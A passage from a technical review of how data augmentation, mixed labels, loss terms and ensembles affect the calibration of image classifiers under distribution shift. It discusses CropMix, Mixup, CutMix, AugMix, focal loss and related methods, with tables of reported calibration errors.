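
Soft crops reduced the ECE on ImageNetV2 by 6.7 points but raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, so better accuracy explains little of the improvement. If the standard network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on ImageNetV2 was about 75%. The mean confidence of the network trained on soft crops was at most 70%.

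The ECEs on the two datasets are nearly equal, but this could happen even if confidence does not follow accuracy under shift. The network could be underconfident by 2.4 points on ImageNet and overconfident by 2.4 points on ImageNetV2. That 4.8-point change would match the rise in the standard network's ECE. Underconfidence on clean images is plausible because the training targets are lower, and overconfidence could then return on a dataset harder than ImageNetV2.

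The visible share of the image can also differ from the visible share of the object. A crop that removes a tenth of the image gets a target of 0.99, even if the removed part contained the only bird. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that objects occupy different proportions of an image. *Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2020) instead sets the target from the object's size, and *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) sets it from the distance between the altered image and the clean training data.

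### CropMix

Han, Petersson and colleagues (2022), in *CropMix*, try to make wrong labels less likely by blending crops of different sizes from the same photograph. With three crops, the method works as follows:

1. Split the range of area fractions, (0.01, 1.0), into (0.01, 0.34), (0.34, 0.67) and (0.67, 1.0).
2. Take one crop from each range and resize all three to the same size.
3. Blend two randomly chosen crops pixel by pixel, as λ times the first plus 1 − λ times the second, and blend the result with the third.
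4. Train on the final image with the original label.

Before each blend, they also permute the colour channels of the crop with the smaller weight. In the ImageNet experiments, they randomly set the number of crops to 2, 3 or 4.

The largest crop covers at least two thirds of the photograph, so it usually contains the object. But Han and colleagues draw λ from a beta distribution that strongly favours values near 0 and 1, so with three crops, the largest gets less than a tenth of the total weight in about half of all blends. CropMix can therefore still train a network on an image in which the labelled object is almost invisible.

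#### Calibration on clean images

Han and colleagues compared CropMix with ordinary random resized crops under three training recipes. The simple recipe uses hard labels and no strong augmentation. The second adds label smoothing, a random strong transformation of each image, blending with other images and random erasing. The third, taken from ConvNeXt, combines even more augmentations. Each cell below gives the percentage for ordinary crops, then for CropMix.

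| Recipe and network | Clean accuracy | Clean RMS error | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ResNet-50 | 76.59, 77.60 | 8.81, 7.73 | 4.29, 6.53 | 35.30, 39.12 |
| Simple, ResNet-200 | 78.49, 79.43 | 11.99, 11.79 | 10.84, 15.38 | 38.71, 43.76 |
| Simple, RepVGG | 75.28, 75.65 | 5.24, 4.75 | 3.66, 4.79 | 35.69, 38.70 |
| Second, ResNet-50 | 78.41, 78.71 | 30.62, 19.62 | 9.67, 12.43 | 41.11, 44.25 |
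| Second, RepVGG | 76.24, 76.39 | 24.72, 21.66 | 6.53, 7.75 | 41.17, 42.99 |
| ConvNeXt's, ResNet-50 | 78.67, 78.82 | 26.23, 26.00 | 8.10, 9.68 | 40.80, 41.96 |
| ConvNeXt's, ConvNeXt | 81.72, 81.92 | 8.79, 8.70 | 23.88, 25.65 | 46.68, 48.29 |

RMS error fell in all seven comparisons, but four of the reductions were smaller than half a point. For the ResNet-50 with the simple recipe, accuracy rose by 1.01 points and RMS error fell by 1.08. If that network was overconfident, the gain in accuracy could explain nearly all of the drop in RMS error without any change in confidence.

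Han and colleagues do not report the direction of the error, but the errors of around 25 to 30 points under the stronger recipes are almost certainly underconfidence. A network with 78.4% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 21.6 points on average. Overconfidence could therefore produce an RMS error of 30.6 only if a sizeable group of highly confident predictions were mostly wrong, which is implausible on clean photographs. An underconfident network could easily have an error that large, for example if its mean confidence were 48%. Label smoothing and blending with other images are likely causes.

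If this reading is right, CropMix reduced the calibration error from 30.62 to 19.62 by raising confidence, since accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. The higher confidence improves calibration on clean images but could worsen it on shifted ones, as temperature scaling did for EVA.

CropMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in every comparison, by up to 5 points. Han and colleagues did not measure calibration on these datasets, and another of their experiments shows that clean calibration is a poor substitute for doing so. Compared with blending two crops, pasting a rectangle of one into the other gave the simple-recipe ResNet-50 a lower clean RMS calibration error (7.19) and a higher clean accuracy (77.94%), but lower accuracy on all three shifted datasets.

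#### Where the accuracy gain comes from

In the main comparison, CropMix used area fractions from 0.01 to 1 and ordinary crops used 0.08 to 1, so the wider range could explain some of CropMix's gain. It does not explain all of it, because CropMix still led by 54.5% to 52.9% when both methods used fractions from 0.08 to 1 in a smaller experiment on a tenth of ImageNet.

Splitting the range by size also matters less than the method's description suggests. Over the wider range, accuracy was 52.6% with one crop, 54.8% with three blended crops all drawn from the full range, and 54.9% with each drawn from its own part. The colour permutation contributes more, since replacing it with a horizontal flip lowered the full method's accuracy from 55.2% to 53.9%. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show which ingredient changed the RMS error.

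### Choosing regions and dropping patches

Random crops ignore what the image shows. Other methods choose regions from their content, or remove parts of an image and keep the rest.

| Choice of region | What determines the choice | What the classifier may lose | Calibration evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | chance | the labelled object | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
| Random erasing | chance | the object or its context | indirect, from accuracy under occlusion |
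| Saliency or attention | a model's output or attention weights | evidence that the model does not use | multimodal models on ordinary photographs |
| Predictive entropy | class probabilities for each patch | informative but ambiguous patches | clean face patches |

#### Random erasing

Random erasing blanks out a rectangle of the training image and keeps the label. It can remove the object completely, leaving only the context to support the label. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied the rule of Liu and colleagues to random erasing, lowering the target as the erased area grows. On CIFAR-100, softened labels gave higher accuracy than hard ones, and the advantage grew with larger and more frequent erasures.

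The advantage disappeared when Siedel and colleagues softened the labels in TrivialAugment, which applies one transformation, chosen at random from many, to each image. With the same curve, average accuracy on corrupted images fell from 62.6% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.0% to 26.4% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A rotation and a change of contrast destroy different amounts of information, so one curve may not suit both.

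Training targets may be too high even when they follow a curve modelled on human vision. Liu and colleagues covered 80% of each ImageNet validation image with a random square. Accuracy was 3.4% for the standard ResNet-50 and 19.0% for the one trained with soft crops and RandAugment. The training target at that visibility is 0.36, so if the second network's confidence matched the target, it would be overconfident by 17 points. Liu and colleagues did not measure confidence on the covered images.

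#### Saliency and attention

A saliency map usually shows which regions of an image matter to a particular model. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) estimates how much each patch matters to a vision transformer by keeping a random 10% of the patches, 1,000 times. A patch's impact is the average probability of the predicted class when the patch is kept, minus the average when it is removed. The kept patches form square blocks because keeping scattered patches generally changed the prediction too little. This suggests that neighbouring patches carry much of the same information, and that dropping scattered patches removes less evidence than cropping.

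The reference is the transformer's prediction on the full image, whether or not it is correct. If the transformer classifies a husky as a cat, the map marks the patches that support "cat". Selecting these patches would preserve the error and discard evidence against it.

*PatchGen* (2026) learns a soft mask that weights each patch, aiming to keep those that predict the label. Its robustness guarantee covers shifts that change only the rest of the image, and it assumes that the ideal patches predict the label in the same way in every domain. The learned mask only approximates those ideal patches. If sheep always appear on grass in training, a mask that keeps the grass may classify the training images as well as one that keeps the animal, but the guarantee won't hold for that mask when the background changes.

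#### Confidence after dropping patches

Attention weights sum to one however many patches remain, so they give no direct sign that evidence is missing. In the earlier example, one important patch received half the attention and 196 others shared the rest. If the selector keeps the important patch and 19 others, the important patch's share rises to 91%. If the selector drops the important patch, the remaining patches share all the attention.

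*Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) measured calibration directly in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. It tested several ways of reducing an image to 64 patch representations, using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. FastV and PDrop keep patches with high attention, while DivPrune and CDPruner favour a varied selection. The effect on calibration depended strongly on the method. DivPrune and CDPruner had an ECE below 0.01 without correction, so dropping patches does not always make confidence unreliable.

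A temperature fitted before pruning did not transfer to the pruned models. It left an ECE of 0.178 for FastV and 0.124 for PDrop, and raised the ECE of DivPrune and CDPruner to about 0.04. Fitting a new temperature to each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less but could not restore the ranking. With FastV, AUROC stayed at 0.674, down from 0.801 before pruning.

Most errors were "no" answers about objects that were present, as expected if the selector had removed the object. A correction that also used the predicted answer could therefore assign lower confidence to "no" answers, and it raised the AUROC to at least 0.81 for every method. These results apply only partly to image classifiers, which cannot answer "no" and must divide all their probability among the listed classes even when the selector has removed the object.

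### Selection by the model's own confidence

Choosing the patches with the lowest predictive entropy seems sensible, since a patch of blank sky rarely identifies an animal. The trouble is that low entropy is not evidence that the patch shows the object. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate cows from camels on photographs where cows stand on grass and camels on sand. It now receives a picture of a camel on grass:

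| Patch | Probability of cow | Probability of camel | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Animal | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The entropy rule keeps the grass patch, and the classifier predicts "cow" with confidence 0.95. Averaging over the two patches would also give the wrong answer, but with confidence 0.63. Selection makes the error more confident and discards the only patch that indicated the right class. Training further on the selected patches makes the network rely even more on the background.

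De Coninck and colleagues use the same property to find unwanted cues. They built training sets of 3,000 men and 3,000 women. In one, 2,000 of the women and none of the men had blond hair. A patch classifier trained to recognise hair colour was most confident around the hair. They masked or added noise to the most confident regions, such as the top 30%, then trained a separate network to classify gender. They report that this reduced the harm from the bias. A selector that kept confident regions for the gender task could instead concentrate on the hair. Someone must name the unwanted cue before their method can be used, but a selector can follow a cue that nobody has noticed.

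A classifier can be well calibrated over all patches but less so on the patches that a selection rule picks. De Coninck and colleagues' patch classifiers for age were noticeably less well calibrated at high confidence. Such predictions were rare, so they added little to the ECE, but a rule that selects patches with low entropy picks them first.

Evidence from whole images suggests that distribution shift makes this worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that selection by confidence fell further short of a perfect ordering as CIFAR-10-C corruptions became more severe. On satellite images, *Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that confidence tracked correctness on clean data but did not reliably identify errors under shift. A patch selector also relies on confidence, though neither result concerns regions within an image.

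An alternative is to compare several views of an image without discarding any. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) apply small zooms, shifts, flips and contrast changes to a test image and average the softmax outputs. They use the average for the predicted class as the confidence, so disagreement between views lowers it. This improved the ranking of right and wrong predictions on several datasets, including ImageNet. They evaluated only this ranking, and averaging could make an underconfident network even more underconfident. The method also cannot reveal reliance on a background that looks the same in every view. Detecting that would require replacing the background and checking whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

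## Mixing regions from several images

CropMix blends crops of one image and keeps its label. Mixup and CutMix combine images that usually belong to different classes, so they mix the labels as well. Mixed labels lower a network's confidence, sometimes enough to make an overconfident network underconfident.

### Mixup and CutMix

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced Mixup in 2017. It blends two training images, x_A and x_B, pixel by pixel and blends their one-hot labels in the same proportion:

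x = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B

y = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The mixing ratio λ is a random draw from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, most ratios are near 0 or 1, so one image dominates. If the two images have different classes, the larger label weight averages 0.90 at α = 0.2, 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.69 at α = 2.

CutMix, from 2019, pastes a rectangle of one image into the other. Let M be a mask that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and let ⊙ stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a rectangle of w by h pixels in an image of W by H,

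x = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

λ = 1 − wh / (WH)

and the label formula is the same as for Mixup.

Suppose x_A shows a dog and x_B a bird against the sky. A patch of 123 × 123 pixels from x_B covers 30% of a 224 × 224 image, so the label becomes 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "bird", even if the patch contains only sky. The network can then lower its loss by associating blue sky with birds. The label would also still be 0.7 "dog" if the patch hid the dog completely.

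### Choosing regions by saliency

Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, try to keep the important parts of both images visible. They measure saliency by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how strongly a small change at each place would affect the loss. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for each image and average it over a grid, whose size varies at random from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 regions.
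2. Give each region a mask value of 0, ½ or 1, which shows one image, an equal blend or the other image. The choice favours the more salient image, but also keeps neighbouring regions similar and the overall proportions close to a randomly drawn λ.
3. Move the salient blocks of each image to places where the mask shows that image, with a cost that grows with distance.
4. Weight the two labels by the average mask value.

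In the example, the bird would probably move into the visible 30%. Both classes in the label would then appear in the image, but their weights would still depend on area instead of evidence, so a patch containing the whole bird would get the same 0.3 as a patch containing one wing.

Puzzle Mix lowered the error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 21.1% to 16.0%. Without the third step the error was 16.4%, so most of the gain does not depend on moving the blocks.

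Kim, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Mixup*, extend the choice from two images to a whole group. Each region of an output image can come from any of 20 training images, on a 4 × 4 grid. The method looks for the set of outputs that minimises

−(saliency shown) + β · (source changes between neighbouring regions) + γ · max(τ, similarity between outputs) − η · log(prior probability of the mixing ratios)

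Without the similarity term, every output would be the same best combination. The threshold τ limits this penalty because, without a limit, many outputs were single, unmixed images. The label again weights each source image by its share of the area. A training step on ImageNet took 0.96 seconds with Co-Mixup and 0.37 seconds without mixing.

### How mixed labels lower confidence

With a mixed label, the network cannot keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logit of one class. With a label of 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "bird", the cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly those values. Predicting 0.95 and 0.05 raises it to 0.93.

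This would not matter for ordinary photographs if the network could determine the mixing ratio of every image, since it could then give unmixed images a probability close to 1. Real networks are less precise. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between values of λ from 0.8 to 1, and that all values in this range are equally common. Its best prediction for the whole group is 0.9, so test images also receive 0.9, even though they are all unmixed.

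The network is then underconfident if it classifies more than 90% of them correctly. Mixing therefore corrects overconfidence only when it lowers confidence by about the right amount, and the formulas for Mixup and CutMix do not tie that amount to the network's accuracy.

### One comparison on three datasets

In the Co-Mixup experiments, Kim and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins on clean test images. The table gives the results in per cent.

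| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Mixup | 17.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| CutMix | 5.6 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Puzzle Mix | 7.5 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Co-Mixup | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Mixup has the highest calibration error in the table on CIFAR-100 and the lowest on ImageNet. The direction of the errors helps explain this difference. In reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained the ordinary way were overconfident, while those trained with mixing methods other than Co-Mixup tended to be underconfident.

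If each network erred in one direction only, Mixup lowered confidence relative to accuracy on all three datasets. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) fell by 21.6 points on CIFAR-100, from +3.9 to −17.7, and by 10.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet it fell by 4.7 or 7.1 points, depending on whether the final gap of 1.2 points was over- or underconfidence. The drop on ImageNet was roughly equal to the initial overconfidence there, while the drop on CIFAR-100 was more than five times that dataset's initial overconfidence.

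The mixing ratio may be one reason the drops differ. Kim and colleagues chose α for the competing methods from 0.2, 1 and 2, unless the original papers specified a value. R-Mix, a later method described below, uses α = 1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet. If the Mixup networks had similar settings, their labels were much softer on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

Other differences could also matter. The ImageNet network was a 50-layer ResNet trained for 100 passes through the data. The Tiny-ImageNet network had 18 layers and trained for 1,200 passes, and the CIFAR-100 networks trained for 300. None of these differences alone explains the table, since CutMix, unlike Mixup, did worst on Tiny-ImageNet. Mixup improved calibration in some cases in the table and harmed it in others, so neither effect holds in general.

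Some differences are also too small to interpret. On the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-100 test set, a perfectly calibrated network could have a ten-bin ECE of up to roughly 1% by chance alone. Co-Mixup's 1.9% is not far above that.

#### Saliency or unmixed images

Co-Mixup's low errors suggest that choosing regions by saliency prevents underconfidence, but training on unmixed images could also explain them. To compute saliency, the method passes the unmixed images through the network. Kim and colleagues keep the weight gradients from this pass and use them in training. The network therefore also learns from unmixed images with hard labels, which should raise its confidence on unmixed test images.

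Puzzle Mix can use the same extra gradients, which Kim, Choo and Song found improved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Training ordinary Mixup with these gradients, and Co-Mixup without them, would show how much of the advantage comes from saliency.

### R-Mix, ContextMix and S²-FracMix

Luu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Expeditious Saliency-guided Mix-up through Random Gradient Thresholding*, doubt that regions need to be chosen carefully. Changing only the learning-rate schedule raised CutMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.7% to 80.6%, which was higher than Co-Mixup's under either schedule, even though CutMix pastes many uninformative patches.

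R-Mix divides each image's regions into salient and non-salient ones using a random threshold. It shows the salient image where only one of the two is salient, and elsewhere blends them as Mixup does. This avoids Co-Mixup's optimisation, and training takes about twice as long as ordinary training instead of three times as long.

*ContextMix* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids pasting patches that miss the object, and does so without using saliency. It shrinks the whole second image to fit the rectangle, so a patch covering 30% of the area shows the bird and its surroundings in miniature. Each image's label is still weighted by its share of the area.

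Both papers report ECE for methods that the Co-Mixup experiments also covered, and the results conflict. The table gives all values in per cent. The CIFAR-100 values in the R-Mix column are for an 18-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet values are for ResNet-50s.

| Training | CIFAR-100, Co-Mixup experiments | CIFAR-100, R-Mix experiments | ImageNet, Co-Mixup experiments | ImageNet, ContextMix experiments |
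|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Mixup | 17.7 | 18.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| CutMix | 5.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Puzzle Mix | 7.5 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Co-Mixup | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 | – |
| R-Mix | – | 3.7 | – | – |
| ContextMix | – | – | – | 2.8 |

On ImageNet, Mixup and CutMix rank in opposite orders in the ContextMix and Co-Mixup papers. Training length may partly explain this, since the ContextMix networks trained for 300 passes over the data and the Co-Mixup networks for 100. On CIFAR-100, the error reported for CutMix differs between the papers by a factor of three, and the error for ordinary training by a factor of more than two. These differences are as large as those between methods, so a new method's lead over results taken from another paper is weak evidence that it is better.

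Luu and colleagues conclude that saliency-guided methods tend to be the best calibrated. In their results, however, Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal features and ignores saliency, had an ECE of 7.6%, slightly lower than that of the saliency-guided Puzzle Mix. In the ContextMix experiments, Kim and colleagues interpret higher ECEs as overconfidence and lower ones as relative underconfidence, but Puzzle Mix's ECE of 4.1% could result from either.

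#### Mixing an image with itself

*S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixed labels by taking all the regions it mixes from the same photograph, so the label stays the same. The method cuts out random patches at half and a quarter of the image's width and height, and keeps those with enough salient content. It blends each patch with a fractal pattern at a weight of 0.2, rotates the patch's salient part by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches to full size, averages them and blends the result with the original image.

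The full method randomly alternates between the self-mixing step and Mixup, CutMix or ResizeMix (which pastes a shrunken image, much as ContextMix does), so many training images still have mixed labels. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an ECE of 2.8%, the lowest in the comparison. Islam and colleagues report accuracy with and without the alternation (82.7% and 81.7%), but only one ECE, so it remains unknown how much the unmixed labels contribute to calibration.

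Mixing hard and soft labels could be the reason for the low error. Hard labels raise the model's confidence and soft labels lower it, so the proportion of each determines its final confidence.

### AugMix on corrupted images

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, also mix an image only with altered copies of itself. AugMix works in four steps:

1. Make three altered copies of the image, each with one to three random operations such as rotation or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
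2. Average the copies with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixed version.

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the original image plus a penalty for inconsistent predictions:

loss = CE(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p_mix1; p_mix2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean, and is zero when the predictions agree. Here λ is a weight, not a mixing ratio. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes.

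Both the mixing and the penalty contribute to accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, a wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random operations alone. Mixing the altered copies reduced the error to 13.1%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%. Combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues plotted the RMS calibration error of a ResNet-50 at each corruption severity on ImageNet-C. With AugMix, calibration error stayed almost level even as classification error rose, a much better result than with standard training. This is one of the few direct measurements of calibration under shift for any mixing method. However, the curve could also be nearly level if the model were underconfident on clean images and became equally overconfident on corrupted ones.

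The CIFAR-10 results allow a closer look. The table gives averages over four convolutional networks, in per cent.

| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | RMS error, clean | RMS error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix has the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. Much of its advantage on corrupted images comes from higher accuracy. With standard training, corruption lowered accuracy by 23.6 points and raised RMS calibration error by 17.3 points, or 0.73 per point of accuracy lost. With AugMix, accuracy fell by 7.4 points and RMS calibration error rose by 4.9, which is only slightly less per point lost (0.66).

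### Mixup on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Mixup has by far the highest calibration error in the table on clean images but the second lowest on corrupted ones. Someone choosing between Mixup and CutMix by clean calibration would pick CutMix, which has an error of 4.2% compared with Mixup's 13.9%. On corrupted images, however, CutMix has an error of 19.6% and Mixup 11.4%.

The likely explanation is that underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that corruption adds, as it did for the newer models on ImageNet-C. If Mixup's networks began about 14 points underconfident and corruption raised the gap by 17 points, as it did under standard training, they would end up about 3 points overconfident on average. The measured 11.4% is higher, which could happen if the networks remained underconfident on mild corruptions and became overconfident on severe ones, since these errors would partly cancel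 in the 3-point average.

Hendrycks and colleagues used weaker weight decay for Mixup than for the other methods. Guo and colleagues had associated weaker weight decay with more overconfidence, so this setting is unlikely to have caused Mixup's underconfidence.

#### New backgrounds

Most other results for mixing methods under shift are only about accuracy. In the Puzzle Mix experiments on CIFAR-100-C, for example, Kim and colleagues found an error of 42.5% with Puzzle Mix, 32.2% with AugMix and 29.9% with both.

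CutMix did badly in one test of unfamiliar backgrounds. In the Co-Mixup experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the labelled object's bounding box in each ImageNet photograph and replaced everything around it with another photograph. The error was 41.6% with ordinary training, 39.4% with Mixup, 38.8% with Co-Mixup and 46.2% with CutMix. These test images look just like CutMix's training images, so if the box covers 30% of the picture, CutMix has trained the network to give most of its probability to the class of the surrounding photograph, which the test counts as an error. With noise added to the background instead, the error was 27.1% with CutMix and 29.2% with ordinary training.

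In the ContextMix experiments, ContextMix had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A, at 9.6%, compared with 7.3% for CutMix, 5.7% for Mixup and zero for ordinary training. The gain over ordinary training overstates the benefit, because ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 models misclassified. The experiments did not measure the classifiers' confidence on these images.

#### Keeping the ordinary loss

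Lower confidence on every image can make unfamiliar images harder to detect, because familiar ones also look uncertain. Islam and colleagues compared how well six training methods detect unfamiliar images. Mixup scored lowest at 71.7, compared with 74.4 for CutMix, 84.9 for AugMix and 90.4 for S²-FracMix. They also reported one calibration error per method, without separating clean from corrupted images. Mixup had a lower error than AugMix (13.0% versus 18.8%), whereas the CIFAR-10 table shows the reverse.

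Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose a simple remedy in *Using Mixup as a Regularizer Can Surprisingly Improve Accuracy and Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They keep the ordinary loss on unmixed images and add the Mixup loss to it:

loss = CE(unmixed image, hard label) + η · CE(mixed image, mixed label)

They found that Mixup alone gave high predictive entropy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The combined loss separated the two better and, in most of their tests, also gave better uncertainty estimates under covariate shift. This fits the suspicion that some of Co-Mixup's good calibration comes from the extra gradients from unmixed images.

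### Mixing combined with ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. The confidence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' mean confidence, and is often lower. If one network predicts (0.8, 0.2) and another (0.3, 0.7), their mean confidence is 0.75, but the averaged prediction is (0.55, 0.45), with confidence 0.55. This reduction is useful when the networks are overconfident. Networks trained with Mixup may already be underconfident, in which case averaging increases the calibration error.

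Here is an invented example in which the ensemble gains three points of accuracy in either case:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.83 | 0.86 | +0.03 |
| One Mixup network | 0.81 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Ensemble of Mixup networks | 0.84 | 0.71 | −0.13 |

Mixup and ensembling each reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy when used alone. Together they give the highest accuracy but also the largest gap. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They traced it to underconfidence, because soft labels and averaging both lower confidence and their effects add up.

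Their fix applies Mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. During training, they compare mean confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images. If cat images have a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, the model is overconfident on cats, so they keep using Mixup for that class. If truck images have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.96, they turn Mixup off for trucks. They report that this kept the accuracy gained from combining the two techniques and restored good calibration.

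If the held-out images are clean, switching Mixup off for an underconfident class could increase overconfidence under shift, as temperature scaling did for EVA.

Stickland and Murray (2020) got better results from combining augmentation with ensembles in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*. Training each member with a different augmentation improved both accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and their corrupted versions. The two findings are compatible, because an image can be altered without softening its label, so the members need not start out underconfident. Members trained differently are also likely to disagree most on images unlike the training data. Averaging would then lower confidence more on shifted images than on clean ones, whereas soft labels tend to lower it on both.

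## Correcting confidence with loss terms, rescaling and ensembles

Mixed labels lower a network's confidence but require blended images. Label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss change only the loss and use ordinary images, while post-hoc corrections and ensembles change the probabilities after training. These methods all share a weakness under distribution shift, because developers tune them on clean images and then use them on images that the network classifies less accurately.

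### Loss terms that limit confidence

For n classes and a smoothing strength λ, label smoothing replaces the one-hot label y with

ỹ = (1 − λ)y + λ/n

Entropy regularisation keeps the hard label but subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the cross-entropy, which rewards less certain predictions:

loss = CE(p, y) − α · H(p)

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability p_y of the true class grows:

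loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ · ln p_y

With focal loss at γ = 3, an image whose true class has probability p_y = 0.9 adds only 0.0001 to the loss, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy. Enlarging the logits of images the network already classifies confidently therefore reduces the loss very little. A common version uses γ = 5 where p_y is below 0.2 and γ = 3 elsewhere.

The table shows how strongly each loss term limits confidence on a group of training images that a two-class network cannot tell apart. For each loss, it gives the predicted probability of the group's more common label at which the loss is lowest.

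| Loss | All images have the same label | 90% have the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| Entropy regularisation, α = 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing and entropy regularisation | 0.964 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1 | 0.65 |

Entropy regularisation does little to limit the network's confidence when all the labels agree. Its reward for spreading the probability cannot exceed α ln n, whereas the penalty from label smoothing grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Large networks can memorise their training images, so the first column often applies to them.

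Focal loss gives a confidence of 0.65 where it should be 0.90, so with unlimited data it would make a network severely underconfident. In practice, overfitting raises confidence and focal loss lowers it, but the formula does not ensure that these effects cancel.

#### Effects on shifted images

Zhang and colleagues tested label smoothing and focal loss on six shifted datasets in the experiments for their own method. The table gives ECE in per cent, before and after temperature scaling (TS). The first three datasets contain synthetic corruptions. The others are WILDS datasets of tissue slides, camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) and satellite images. The networks are DenseNet-121s, except for a ResNet-50 on iWildCam.

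| Images | Cross-entropy | with TS | Label smoothing | with TS | Focal loss | with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.8 | 36.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 47.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| iWildCam | 15.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| FMoW | 41.9 | 5.7 | 33.6 | 6.9 | 28.7 | 4.1 |

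Without temperature scaling, both loss terms reduced calibration error on all six datasets. After scaling, ordinary cross-entropy did better than label smoothing on five of them. A low calibration error before scaling is therefore a poor guide to which loss will work best after it.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of the focal-loss network from 15% to 48%. Focal loss had probably left the network underconfident on clean images, so scaling worsened its calibration under shift, as it did for EVA.

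### A comparison on eight tasks

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London, covers more kinds of shift than any of the studies above. Its eight tasks use shifts found in real image collections.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | some subtypes of each animal group | other subtypes |
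| Entity30 | 30 | some subtypes of each category | other subtypes |
| iWildCam | 182 | camera traps at some locations | other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | tissue slides from three hospitals | two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Retina | 5 | EyePACS collection | Messidor and Aptos collections |
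| Mammograms | 4 | one scanner | five other scanners and a second image type |

Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch on each task (two ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-tiny). They also fine-tuned four foundation models (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE) on each task, and a fifth, BiomedCLIP, on the four medical ones. They trained each of these 84 combinations of model and task with five losses (cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation), which gave 420 models.

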